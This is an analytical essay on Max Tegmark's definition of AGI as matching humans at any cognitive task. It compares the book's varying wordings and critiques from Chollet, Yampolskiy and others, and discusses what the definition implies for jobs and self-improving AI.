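# Max Tegmark's definition of AGI as matching humans at any cognitive task

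## What Tegmark wrote and how the wording varies

In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark (2017) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the "ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans". A cognitive task is one that people do by thinking rather than by strength or dexterity, such as translating a letter or planning a budget. A program that can only play chess does not meet the definition, even if it plays better than anyone alive. Researchers call such a program narrow AI.

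Tegmark is a Swedish-American professor of physics at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he founded with four others in 2014 to help keep powerful technologies, especially AI, beneficial. *Life 3.0* is his book for general readers about what AI may do to human life over decades and, more speculatively, over billions of years. The title refers to the last of three stages of life. Bacteria (Life 1.0) evolve both their bodies and their behavior. Humans (Life 2.0) evolve their bodies but learn most of what they know. Life 3.0, which doesn't exist yet, would also redesign its own hardware, and Tegmark thinks AGI could bring it about.

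Tegmark defines AGI in a table of terms, which he calls a cheat sheet, near the front of the book. He included the table because he thinks many arguments about AI arise when people use the same word to mean different things. He wants readers to know what he means by his terms, and doesn't claim that his definitions are better than anyone else's.

### From intelligence to superintelligence

Tegmark's definition of AGI is one of a series that starts with intelligence, which he defines as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". He deliberately leaves "complex" vague, and uses speech as an analogy. Newborns can't speak and radio hosts can, but he sees little point in deciding whether a toddler who knows ten words, or five hundred, counts as able to speak. He also defines "goal" broadly. Anything has a goal, in his sense, if its behavior is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause,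 so a heat-seeking missile has one.

Tegmark defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish a narrow set of goals, and general intelligence as the ability to accomplish "virtually any goal, including learning". Universal intelligence is the ability to *acquire* general intelligence, given data and resources. In chapter 2, he places the threshold for universal intelligence at the point where a system can design AI. He compares this threshold to Alan Turing's discovery that any computer with a certain minimum set of operations can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A universally intelligent system that lacked social skills could acquire them if it had that goal.

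In the story that opens the book, a secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus. At launch on a Friday morning, it lags far behind people in many areas, including social skills, and is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems, though vastly faster. By Sunday night it has made an animated film that leaves some of its makers in tears. Tegmark explains that Prometheus had been bad at making movies for the same reason that the director James Cameron was bad at it when he was born. On Friday morning, Prometheus is clearly not AGI by the cheat sheet's definition, since people beat it at many cognitive tasks. It looks much more like universal intelligence, which depends on what a system can become.

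AGI is the first term in the table whose definition refers to humans, and its entry is preceded by "Human-level" in square brackets. Superintelligence is then defined as general intelligence "far beyond human level". These references to humans are a little odd, because Tegmark introduces the table by saying that he generally prefers definitions free of anthropocentric bias.

Tegmark rejects ranking minds on a single scale like IQ. He thinks there is no sensible answer to whether a program that can only play chess is more intelligent than one that can only play Go. He would call a third program more intelligent than both if it does at least as well as they do at every goal and strictly better at one or more.

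The definition of AGI has nearly the same form. Write a(t) for how well a system does at task t, and h(t) for how well humans do. The system is AGI when

a(t) ≥ h(t) for every cognitive task t.

Tegmark's definition requires an AI to match humans at every cognitive task, so exceeding them at one can't make up for falling short at another. By this definition, getting better at chess would not have brought IBM's Deep Blue computer any closer to AGI. It beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but, as Tegmark remarks, couldn't have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe.

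### "Any cognitive task" and "any goal"

When Tegmark returns to the definition in chapter 2, on page 52, he refers to any goal instead of any cognitive task. He writes that the AI researchers Shane Legg, Mark Gubrud and Ben Goertzel popularized the term AGI to mean "the ability to accomplish any goal at least as well as humans", and that he'll stick with their definition.

Taken literally, this is a stricter standard, because any cognitive task can be someone's goal but many goals are not cognitive tasks. A system that meets the wording on page 52 therefore meets the one in the cheat sheet, but the reverse doesn't hold. Chapter 2 has examples of goals that go beyond cognitive tasks. Tegmark writes that a healthy child with enough training can get fairly good at any language, vocation or sport. In the next paragraph he imagines a robotic assistant that cooks an Italian dinner, from looking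 up recipes to paying the cashier and grating the Parmesan. An AI that exists only in a data center could plan that dinner as well as any cook, but it couldn't grate the cheese. This limitation doesn't count against it under "any cognitive task", though it seems to under "any goal".

I say "seems" is the right word only because of a point that Tegmark makes elsewhere.

In chapter 1, Tegmark notes that a rich enough AI with no body could pay people to do things for it. If hiring a cook counts as accomplishing the goal of having dinner, the two wordings are closer in meaning. They still differ, because someone whose goal is to run a marathon doesn't accomplish it by paying a runner.

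Tegmark probably never meant the two wordings to differ, but the one in the cheat sheet is the better candidate for his definition. He tells readers to return to the cheat sheet whenever a word puzzles them, repeats "any cognitive task" in a figure caption in chapter 1, and ends chapter 2 by asking how long it will take until machines can out-compete us at "*all* cognitive tasks". The cheat sheet wording also suits his argument better. He insists that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, needs only an internet connection to cause trouble, not a robot body. A definition of AGI that also required physical skills, such as playing tennis, would exclude the systems that worry him.

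The credit Tegmark gives on page 52 is also doubtful. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he was looking for a book title to replace "Real AI" when Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and that someone pointed him to Gubrud's 1997 use of the term only some years later. Gubrud's definition was also different. *Position* (2023), a paper by Morris and colleagues on how to measure progress toward AGI, quotes his definition, which describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and could replace human intelligence at almost any stage of industrial or military work. The same paper classes Legg's and Goertzel's usage as human-level performance on cognitive tasks, which is closer to Tegmark's cheat sheet than to the "any goal" wording he attributes to them.

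### Human-level AI and strong AI

Right below AGI in the cheat sheet come "human-level AI" and "strong AI". Tegmark defines each of them in one word: AGI.

The first equation follows from the square brackets. General intelligence implies breadth but no particular level, so "artificial general intelligence" could name any sufficiently broad system, however far above or below us. Tegmark takes the human level to be part of what the acronym has come to mean, and writes "superhuman AGI" when he means something more capable. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, treats "human-level AI" as the more ambiguous term, equivalent to AGI only in some of its meanings. The term could, for example, describe a chess program that only matches or exceeds humans at chess. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Tegmark's own institute, objects in *Keep the Future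 Human* (2025) that people differ enormously in their ability at any given type of task.

In the usage that Tegmark follows, "strong AI" means AI with a broad range of abilities. The Future of Life Institute's introductory web page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, equates narrow AI with weak AI and general AI with strong AI. But the philosopher John Searle had introduced "strong AI" in 1980 for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". He used "weak AI" for the milder view that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

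Searle argued against the strong thesis with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good. Searle concluded that the person understands neither the questions nor the answers, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

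Whether or not the argument works, it separates the two senses of the term. A machine that matched people at every cognitive task by shuffling symbols, without understanding anything, would be strong AI in Tegmark's sense but not in Searle's. A program that really understood simple stories about restaurants but could do nothing else would vindicate Searle's strong AI, though Tegmark would call the program narrow. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* distinguishes the terms for this reason, while AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, part of a set of introductions to AI risk, gives both the original sense and the looser one.

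Tegmark can use the looser one because he deals with consciousness separately. He defines it as subjective experience, gives it its own chapter and calls it irrelevant to AI risk, since if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything. All his other definitions in the chain are about behavior. One sentence in chapter 2 makes this less clear, because it lists understanding and self-awareness among the complex goals one might have, to show how broad his definition of intelligence is. If those count as goals, then "any goal" on page 52 might bring back part of what Searle was asking for. The cheat sheet's "cognitive task" is less likely to do that, as long as one judges a task by its result.

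### Talks, interviews and web pages

Tegmark has since explained AGI to many audiences, rarely in the same words. In a 2018 TED talk, he pictured AI's progress as water rising over a landscape of tasks, with AGI as the point where everything is under water. He describes it in two ways in *Life 3.0*, an episode of Ask Biologist, an Arizona State University podcast, apparently recorded the same year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has its own versions, two on the introductory page and another on its *Artificial Intelligence* page as of October 2026.

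| Where | Wording | Which tasks | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, cheat sheet | "any cognitive task at least as well as humans" | all cognitive tasks | match |
| Tegmark, page 52 | "any goal at least as well as humans" | all goals, bodily ones included | match |
| TED talk, 2018 | "matching human intelligence at all tasks" | all tasks | match |
| Ask A Biologist, early in the interview | "get good at anything, given enough time" | anything, after learning | "good" |
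| Ask A Biologist, later | "everything as well as we humans can" | everything | match |
| Future of Life Institute, introductory page | "outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task" | nearly all cognitive tasks | exceed |
| Future of Life Institute, same page, further down | "better than humans at all cognitive tasks" | all cognitive tasks | exceed |
| Future of Life Institute, AI page, 2026 | "as well as or better than humans at a wide range of tasks" | many tasks | match |

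Like the wording on page 52, the TED wording and the later podcast wording omit "cognitive", so read literally they include physical tasks such as cooking and playing tennis. The early podcast wording differs from the rest. In it, Tegmark describes the broad intelligence of a human child, who can get good at anything given time, and says that this is what AGI means. A machine with a child's capacity to learn would be AGI by this description from the start, but by the cheat sheet's definition only once it had learned to do the cognitive tasks a young child can't, such as filing taxes. The early podcast description is closer to his own definition of universal intelligence.

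FLI's "nearly every" wording is looser than the cheat sheet's in one respect and stricter in another. It would count a machine that beats people at 99 of 100 cognitive tasks and loses at the last, which Tegmark's wording excludes. But it also requires the machine to outperform people, so it would exclude one that exactly equals them at everything, which Tegmark's wording accepts. The later phrase on the same page, "better than humans at all cognitive tasks", is stricter than both, and probably stricter than anyone intended. Two competent tic-tac-toe players always draw, so no machine can be better than a competent human at the game, and the phrase, read literally, makes AGI impossible. Tegmark's "at least as well" avoids this problem because it allows a machine to equal humans.

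The introductory page was probably written as a primer for newcomers, without weighing "nearly" against "all", so the difference in wording should not be read as a dispute. Long stretches of the page match chapter 1 of the book almost word for word, including a first-person remark of sympathy for the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

The 2026 wording, "a wide range of tasks", is the loosest, and it barely distinguishes AGI from the general-purpose systems that the institute describes in the previous paragraph, which "can perform many different tasks". The institute may only be summarizing what companies are trying to build. Still, a reader who relied on that page could call a system AGI even if it fell well short of the definition in Tegmark's book.

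The wording also shifts in the other direction, from matching people to surpassing them. In the TED talk, a few minutes after defining AGI as a match, Tegmark said that "AGI is by definition smarter than us". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, a report on a talk he gave in Lisbon in November 2024, describes AGI as "smarter-than-human AI capable of performing virtually all tasks". That phrase is the reporter's, though the article also quotes Tegmark warning of what happens once AIs "get smarter than we are". A 2025 paper he co-wrote returns to "match or exceed", measured against a well-educated adult.

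Strictly, "by definition" is wrong, because a machine that equaled people at every cognitive task and beat them at none would be AGI by the cheat sheet but no more intelligent than we are. Such a machine is unlikely to exist, though. A pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic, and an AI that matched people at everything else would hardly be worse at arithmetic than a calculator. It would then be at least as good as humans at every cognitive task and strictly better at one, which would make it more intelligent at those tasks by Tegmark's own test.

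## What "any", "cognitive task" and "humans" require

The cheat sheet's definition requires a system to reach the human standard, h(t), on every task t in the set of cognitive tasks, T. Anyone applying it to a real system has to decide what h and T are. Tegmark doesn't list the cognitive tasks or give a rule for recognizing one, and "humans" could refer to typical adults, trained professionals or the best person alive, so the same machine may be AGI on one reading and fall far short on another.

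### An example with five tasks

Suppose T contains only five tasks, and performance on each is measured as a percentile of all people. A system at the 70th percentile does better than about 70 percent of people, and one at the 100th does as well as the best person alive. Here is an invented system, judged by three possible human standards.

| Task | System's percentile | Typical adult (50th) | Expert (90th) | Best person (100th) |
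|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | meets | meets | meets |
| Translation | 99 | meets | meets | fails |
| Programming | 95 | meets | meets | fails |
| Tax planning | 70 | meets | fails | fails |
| Recalling last month's conversations | 40 | fails | fails | fails |
| Overall | average 80.8 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The system isn't AGI under any of the three standards because its recall falls short of each one, and better translation wouldn't change that. If its recall improved from the 40th percentile to the 50th, it would become AGI by the typical-adult standard, though its average would rise only to 82.8. A much weaker system, at exactly the 50th percentile on all five tasks, would already meet that standard.

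Tegmark would probably accept this result, because an average percentile is a single scale of the kind he rejects. In Big Think's *Superintelligence*, he ridicules the idea of an "Athletic Quotient" that would sum up an athlete in one number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, does compute a total score but warns against relying on it. A system could score 90 percent overall but zero on storing long-term memories, leaving it with a form of "amnesia" that severely limits what it can do. The paper reserves the term AGI for a score of 100 percent, which requires passing everything.

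Averages also depend on how much weight each task gets. The average is 80.8 if the five tasks are weighted equally, 60.4 if recall gets 60 percent of the weight and the others get 10 percent each, and 40 if recall gets all the weight. Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce equals the score on the worst task. Requiring a system to pass every task is therefore the same as requiring its average to pass under every choice of weights. I think this is the best argument for "any", because Tegmark doesn't have to defend a particular set of weights, as anyone who prefers an average must.

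Majumdar concludes nearly the opposite, that a standard that depends on the worst task is unstable because adding a single task can overturn the verdict. Majumdar wants anyone who calls a system AGI to specify how often each task comes up, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use, and holds that the claim is undefined otherwise. Such a standard can tolerate some failure, while "any" tolerates none. For example, if a system may fail 5 percent of the tasks it meets, bad memory alone disqualifies it only when more than 5 percent of those tasks require recall.

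### "Any"

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, objects to definitions based on breadth of tasks partly because one can go on listing tasks forever. Under Tegmark's definition, a system that fails to match humans at one cognitive task isn't AGI, but no number of successes can show that a system is AGI, because there is always another task to try.

The same is true of any universal claim. Nobody has tested every piece of copper, but physicists accept that copper conducts electricity because many varied attempts to find an exception have failed. Critics could likewise search for tasks at which people beat the machine, and if they kept finding none, everyone else could provisionally accept that the machine was AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a similar test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues,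 2025) quotes his view that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a benchmark that is easy for humans and impossible for AI.

For this to work, though, critics and defenders have to agree on T and h beforehand. Otherwise a defender can respond to each failure by denying that the task was cognitive, or by pointing out that plenty of people fail it too. The claim would then be irrefutable, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn can happen when goals are vague. Here the vagueness comes more from "cognitive task" and "humans" than from "any".

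Majumdar also argues that no machine can solve every problem in an unrestricted class, because the class would include problems that no algorithm can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever finish running. This is a good objection to defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem, but it doesn't apply to Tegmark's definition. People can't solve the halting problem either, so a machine that fails at it still does at least as well as humans. In effect, "at least as well as humans" limits T to tasks that people can do.

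Most adults can describe from memory the street where they grew up, but a machine can't, because it never grew up anywhere. If "any" is read literally, that failure would disqualify it as AGI. I doubt Tegmark would insist on that, and one of his institute's versions of the definition uses "nearly every", which would allow for such exceptions.

### "Cognitive"

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Later definitions of AGI often left out physical tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that this happened when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

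One reason Tegmark leaves out physical abilities is that the AI he worries about could do its damage online, though leaving them out can seem to make AGI easier to reach. He still needs a way to handle tasks that mix thought and movement. In the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It has to think to work out which cupboard holds the filters, and it needs dexterity to pour the water.

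One could separate the two by having the machine give instructions while a person carries them out. That works well enough for making coffee but badly for surgery, where much of the skill lies in adjusting a movement while making it, and the surgeon's brain does that adjusting too. A robot with excellent motors may also fail to fold a shirt because its software can't work out how to move them, which looks more like a lack of intelligence than a lack of strength. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who exclude motor skills, include a test of how quickly a system can draw circles with a mouse.

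A workable rule would count a task as cognitive if a person could do it remotely with a computer and a phone. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* by Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre, comes close to this rule when it describes the jobs that AGI could take over. The rule puts most accounting inside T and most plumbing outside it. This dividing line is convenient, but it doesn't follow any deep division between mind and body.

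### "Humans"

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks the AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things, so its AI can't either.

Most adults could get the answer to the multiplication (289,421) with a pencil and paper, so whether the AI meets the human standard depends on whether the humans may use these tools. Majumdar lists access to tools, along with culture and education, among the reasons "human" doesn't specify a definite level of performance.

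Other writers set the level very differently. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect several examples, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 chose the average human, and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who in a 2023 book required AGI to beat the smartest humans. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult and explicitly reject a "superhuman aggregate" of everything such adults know between them. Aguirre's chapter does use an aggregate, defining full AGI as matching top experts at essentially all human cognitive tasks. Aguirre concedes that no human has this kind of intelligence.

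Even the typical-adult standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Half of all people reach the median on any one task. If abilities at different tasks were unrelated, only one person in 32 would reach it on all five tasks in the table, and about one in a million on twenty. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real proportions are higher. Still, a system that does as well as a typical adult at *every* task is unlike a typical adult, who is bad at quite a few things.

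Tegmark's definition of human-level AI can be sound even if hardly any individual human meets it, because it defines a kind of machine and compares it with "humans" in the plural, who can meet the standard between them. Someone choosing between a machine and an accountant compares them at accounting, and doesn't mind that the accountant can't speak Finnish. This is a reason to set h(t) by the people who normally do t, who are experts when the work is skilled. The paper Tegmark co-wrote in 2025 sets a lower standard.

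The standard also changes over time. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, points out in the Scientific American article that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. If people keep improving, a machine that once qualified as AGI could stop qualifying even if its abilities stayed the same.

### "Accomplish"

Kriuk criticizes definitions like Tegmark's for counting outputs and ignoring the resources used to produce them. Under such a definition, a machine that needs a century and a billion dollars to translate a letter has still accomplished the task.

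In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects that success at a task reveals little about a system's intelligence unless we know how the system acquired the skill. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the abilities needed to learn it are useful for much else. We can't infer this about a machine, because its developers can give it skill by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. In Chollet's extreme example, a program stores situations along with suitable actions, and in a new situation it uses the action stored with the closest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without learning anything that carried over to other tasks.

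A less extreme case is OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what a system already knows, how much practice it gets and how hard it is to generalize from that practice to the test. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Someone who gets good at Dota 2 in a year is far more intelligent by this measure than a machine that needs 45,000 years, whereas Tegmark's definition treats the two as equal at Dota 2 if they play equally well.

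Tegmark's best reply is that learning is itself a cognitive task. People can learn a new card game in an evening. If T includes learning one that fast, a machine that needs thousands of years of practice isn't AGI, and one can add deadlines and budgets to other tasks in the same way. Chollet's own argument is compatible with this reply. He thinks that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks, and "any cognitive task" includes that one. Although the open-ended list of tasks makes AGI impossible to verify, it also makes AGI hard to fake, because stored answers wouldn't help a machine much if the examiners could invent new tasks after its developers had finished.

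One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Adopting Chollet's approach would also still require deciding which human to compare a system with, because Chollet's AGI, according to Bennett (2025) in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, can generalize and acquire skills at least as well as a human.

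### Are humans general?

The objections so far are about how to apply a human standard. Yampolskiy thinks a human standard is the wrong one for general intelligence, because humans aren't generally intelligent.

He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, then gives examples of things that machines have learned but people can't learn. By 2020, narrow AI could estimate what someone's face looked like from a recording of their voice, extract passwords from the sound of typing, and predict from an image of the retina whether a person smoked.

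He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled the signals, always in the same way. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. A learning program with no built-in assumptions about which inputs are neighbors would learn equally well from the shuffled and unshuffled signals.

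If Yampolskiy is right about these cases, humans are not general intelligences by his definition, and an AI that only matched humans would not be AGI. He also equates AGI with superintelligence.

The argument is sound within its limits, but Tegmark uses a different term for what Yampolskiy calls AGI. *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review of *Life 3.0* on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes page 54 of the book, which describes the ability to accomplish any goal as well as any other intelligent entity. This is close to Yampolskiy's idea of generality, and Tegmark associates it with universal intelligence. What Tegmark calls AGI, Yampolskiy calls human-level AI. Tegmark's definition of AGI is therefore compatible with people being unable to infer a face from a voice.

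In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers, and seems good only because other people are worse. Similarly, they think human intelligence seems general because we don't notice the tasks we can't do.

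They apply this to a definition from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who says AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". They consider it inconsistent to call this general when it covers only tasks humans can do and seems to leave out physical ones. They are criticizing Hassabis, but Tegmark's wording is so similar that the criticism applies to his definition too. They also reject the definition based on a well-educated adult in the paper that Tegmark co-wrote.

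Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. I find this answer more convincing. With enough paper and several centuries, a person could work by hand through a program that produces a face from a voice, but we wouldn't normally say that people can do that task.

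Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. The definition avoids the word "general" but keeps "any task" and "humans", along with the difficulties of both. It also depends on which tasks count as useful, which they leave open.

They also argue that generality is a bad engineering goal, since a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. In the Scientific American article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a related point about minds. Young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning, and she thinks these abilities can be in tension. Such trade-offs might make AGI harder to build as a single uniform system, but they don't count against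 the definition, which concerns what a system can do. The definition would allow a system made of a thousand specialists and a program that chooses between them.

Chollet agrees that humans are specialized. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can climb Everest or swim across a lake, but couldn't function on the surface of Venus. Yet he concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". Any measure of intelligence needs some range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range we can currently assess in a meaningful way. If the range included every possible problem, nothing would count as general, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that all methods do equally well when averaged over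 all possible problems.

People are bad at countless tasks, so "general" is a slightly misleading name for what Tegmark defines. But the definition may still mark an important threshold. Offices, laboratories and governments depend on tasks that people can do, and machines that matched people at those tasks could take over that work.

I think this is a good answer to the complaint that humans are specialized, but a weaker defense of "any". The system in the table could translate and program better than nearly everyone and still fail to be AGI because of its memory. Yampolskiy notes that an AI could be dangerous if it surpassed humans in just a few strategic domains. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI that could engineer a pandemic pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and say that some such systems could arrive before AGI. If the definition matters because of AGI's practical consequences,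 many of them may come well before a machine matches humans at every task.

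## What Tegmark infers about jobs and self-improving AI

In his 2018 TED talk, Tegmark pictures tasks as a landscape that AI is slowly flooding, like a rising sea. He then argues from his definition of AGI that anyone who thinks humans will always do some jobs better is predicting that AGI will never come. Once AGI arrives, he says, AI rather than people will drive further progress in AI, and that progress may be very fast. He adds that AGI is by definition smarter than humans.

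### The task landscape

In Tegmark's landscape metaphor, each point is a task, its height is how hard it is for AI to do that task at human level, and the sea level is what AI can do today. AI matches humans at a task once the sea reaches that task's height. AGI requires the sea to reach the highest point, so when it arrives depends on the hardest task, no matter how many others AI can already do.

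The idea comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Tegmark credits and quotes at length in the book, though not in the talk. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "landscape of human competence" in which height represents how good people are at a task. The lowlands include arithmetic, the foothills include chess, and the peaks include hand-eye coordination and social interaction. People are strong at what has long mattered for survival and weak at most other things, while the potential of computers extends evenly over all tasks. Moravec expected computers to reach the peaks within about half a century.

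In the caption to his drawing of the landscape, Tegmark explains height as "difficulty for computers", which differs slightly from its meaning in Moravec's landscape. For example, forecasting the weather on a particular day three months ahead is very hard for computers, so by the caption it is a mountain. In Moravec's landscape it lies in the lowlands, because people are hopeless at it too. In the talk, the added words "at human level" put it back in the lowlands. That version is better for defining AGI, which only has to match people.

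The landscape still fits the cheat sheet's definition imperfectly. The definition covers only cognitive tasks, but Moravec's peaks include locomotion, so submerging them takes robots as well as thinking machines. The sea also represents what all AI systems can do together, so a thousand narrow programs could flood the whole landscape without any one of them being AGI, at least until someone combined them into a single system.

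### Jobs

According to the talk, people who say there will always be jobs that humans do better "are simply saying that we'll never get AGI". This follows from the talk's definition of AGI as matching humans at all tasks. Jobs consist of tasks, so if a machine does every task at least as well as people, there is no job that people do better.

The definition also implies that AGI could do jobs nobody has thought of yet, since those jobs would still consist of tasks. This answers the common reply that workers will move into new occupations. The argument doesn't depend on employment figures, but in the book Tegmark reports some that cast doubt on the reply. When he ranked American occupations in 2015 by number of workers, the highest-ranked one created by computer technology was software development, in twenty-first place.

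Tegmark's inference about jobs fails if AGI only has to match humans at cognitive tasks. Someone can consistently expect AGI next year and think people will always be better roofers. Tegmark himself wonders whether AI might overtake people at intellectual work so quickly that the last human jobs would be low-tech ones such as massage therapy.

A machine that could do every job might still cost too much to take every job. Tegmark points out that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 cost about $300 million, and that using it to simulate a skilled worker's brain would pay only if renting it cost less than her salary. If an AGI needed $200 of computing to do an hour of bookkeeping that a person does for $30, the person would keep the job despite being no better at bookkeeping than the machine. Later in the talk, Tegmark asks what role humans should have if machines can do everything "better and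 cheaper than us". By including "cheaper", he adds an assumption that his definition of AGI doesn't contain.

People may also prefer to deal with other people. Tegmark allows for this in the talk, saying we might choose to keep some human jobs. In the book, he compares workers to horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them, but it has since more than tripled because people enjoy having them around. The comparison also suggests that mass unemployment could come well before AGI, since tractors replaced horses without being able to do everything a horse can, such as jump a fence.

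A survey of AI researchers shows how much these distinctions can matter. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question was when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was when they could do the same for every *occupation*. Respondents matched probabilities to years, and the survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50 percent probability in 2047 for tasks but only in 2116 for occupations. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164.

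If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Grace and colleagues don't know why it was 69 years later. They note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and that only the question about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also guess that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when machines would actually replace workers instead of when they could.

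The survey told respondents to ignore adoption, but that instruction is easy to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes the occupation question as requiring "economic deployment", the same misreading that the preprint suggests. If either guess is right, many researchers see "machines can do every task" and "machines do every job" as quite different events, even though the survey's definitions make them nearly the same.

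The dates are now mostly of historical interest. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI under a more detailed definition (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050.

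This definition leaves out physical work, as Tegmark's cheat sheet does, but unlike his, it limits how much the AI can cost. An AI could still qualify while costing four times as much as the people it outperforms, and many employers would then keep the people.

### Self-improving AI

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The Future of Life Institute summarizes his key point as "designing smarter AI systems is itself a cognitive task". Applied to Tegmark's definition, the argument begins like this:

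1. AGI can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans.
2. Designing AI is a cognitive task.
3. Therefore, AGI can design AI at least as well as humans.

This inference is valid, but how much it proves depends on which humans AGI has to match. Most adults can't design AI, so an AGI that only has to match a typical adult at each task may be useless as an AI researcher. The argument needs a definition that compares AGI with AI researchers at AI research. Even then, matching one researcher isn't the same as matching a company that employs thousands.

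Even if AGI matches the best researchers, replacing each of them with one AGI working at the same speed would leave the rate of progress unchanged. An intelligence explosion requires AGI to be faster than people or much more numerous. Software can be copied, and Moravec observed in 1998 that what one machine has learned can pass to others, so that each copy is "born" fully educated. But every copy needs a computer to run on, and Tegmark's definition of AGI doesn't specify how powerful that computer must be. He mentions estimates of the brain's computing power that range from that of a $1,000 computer in 2015 to that of a $300 million supercomputer. With $300 million, a laboratory could therefore run anywhere from one to 300,000 extra researchers.

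Thinking is also only part of research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has really improved a model. If thinking takes up a share p of the time needed for a research project, and AI does it k times faster, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. When half the time goes to waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the speed. To speed research up more than tenfold, AI would have to take over more than 90 percent of the time or shorten the experiments too.

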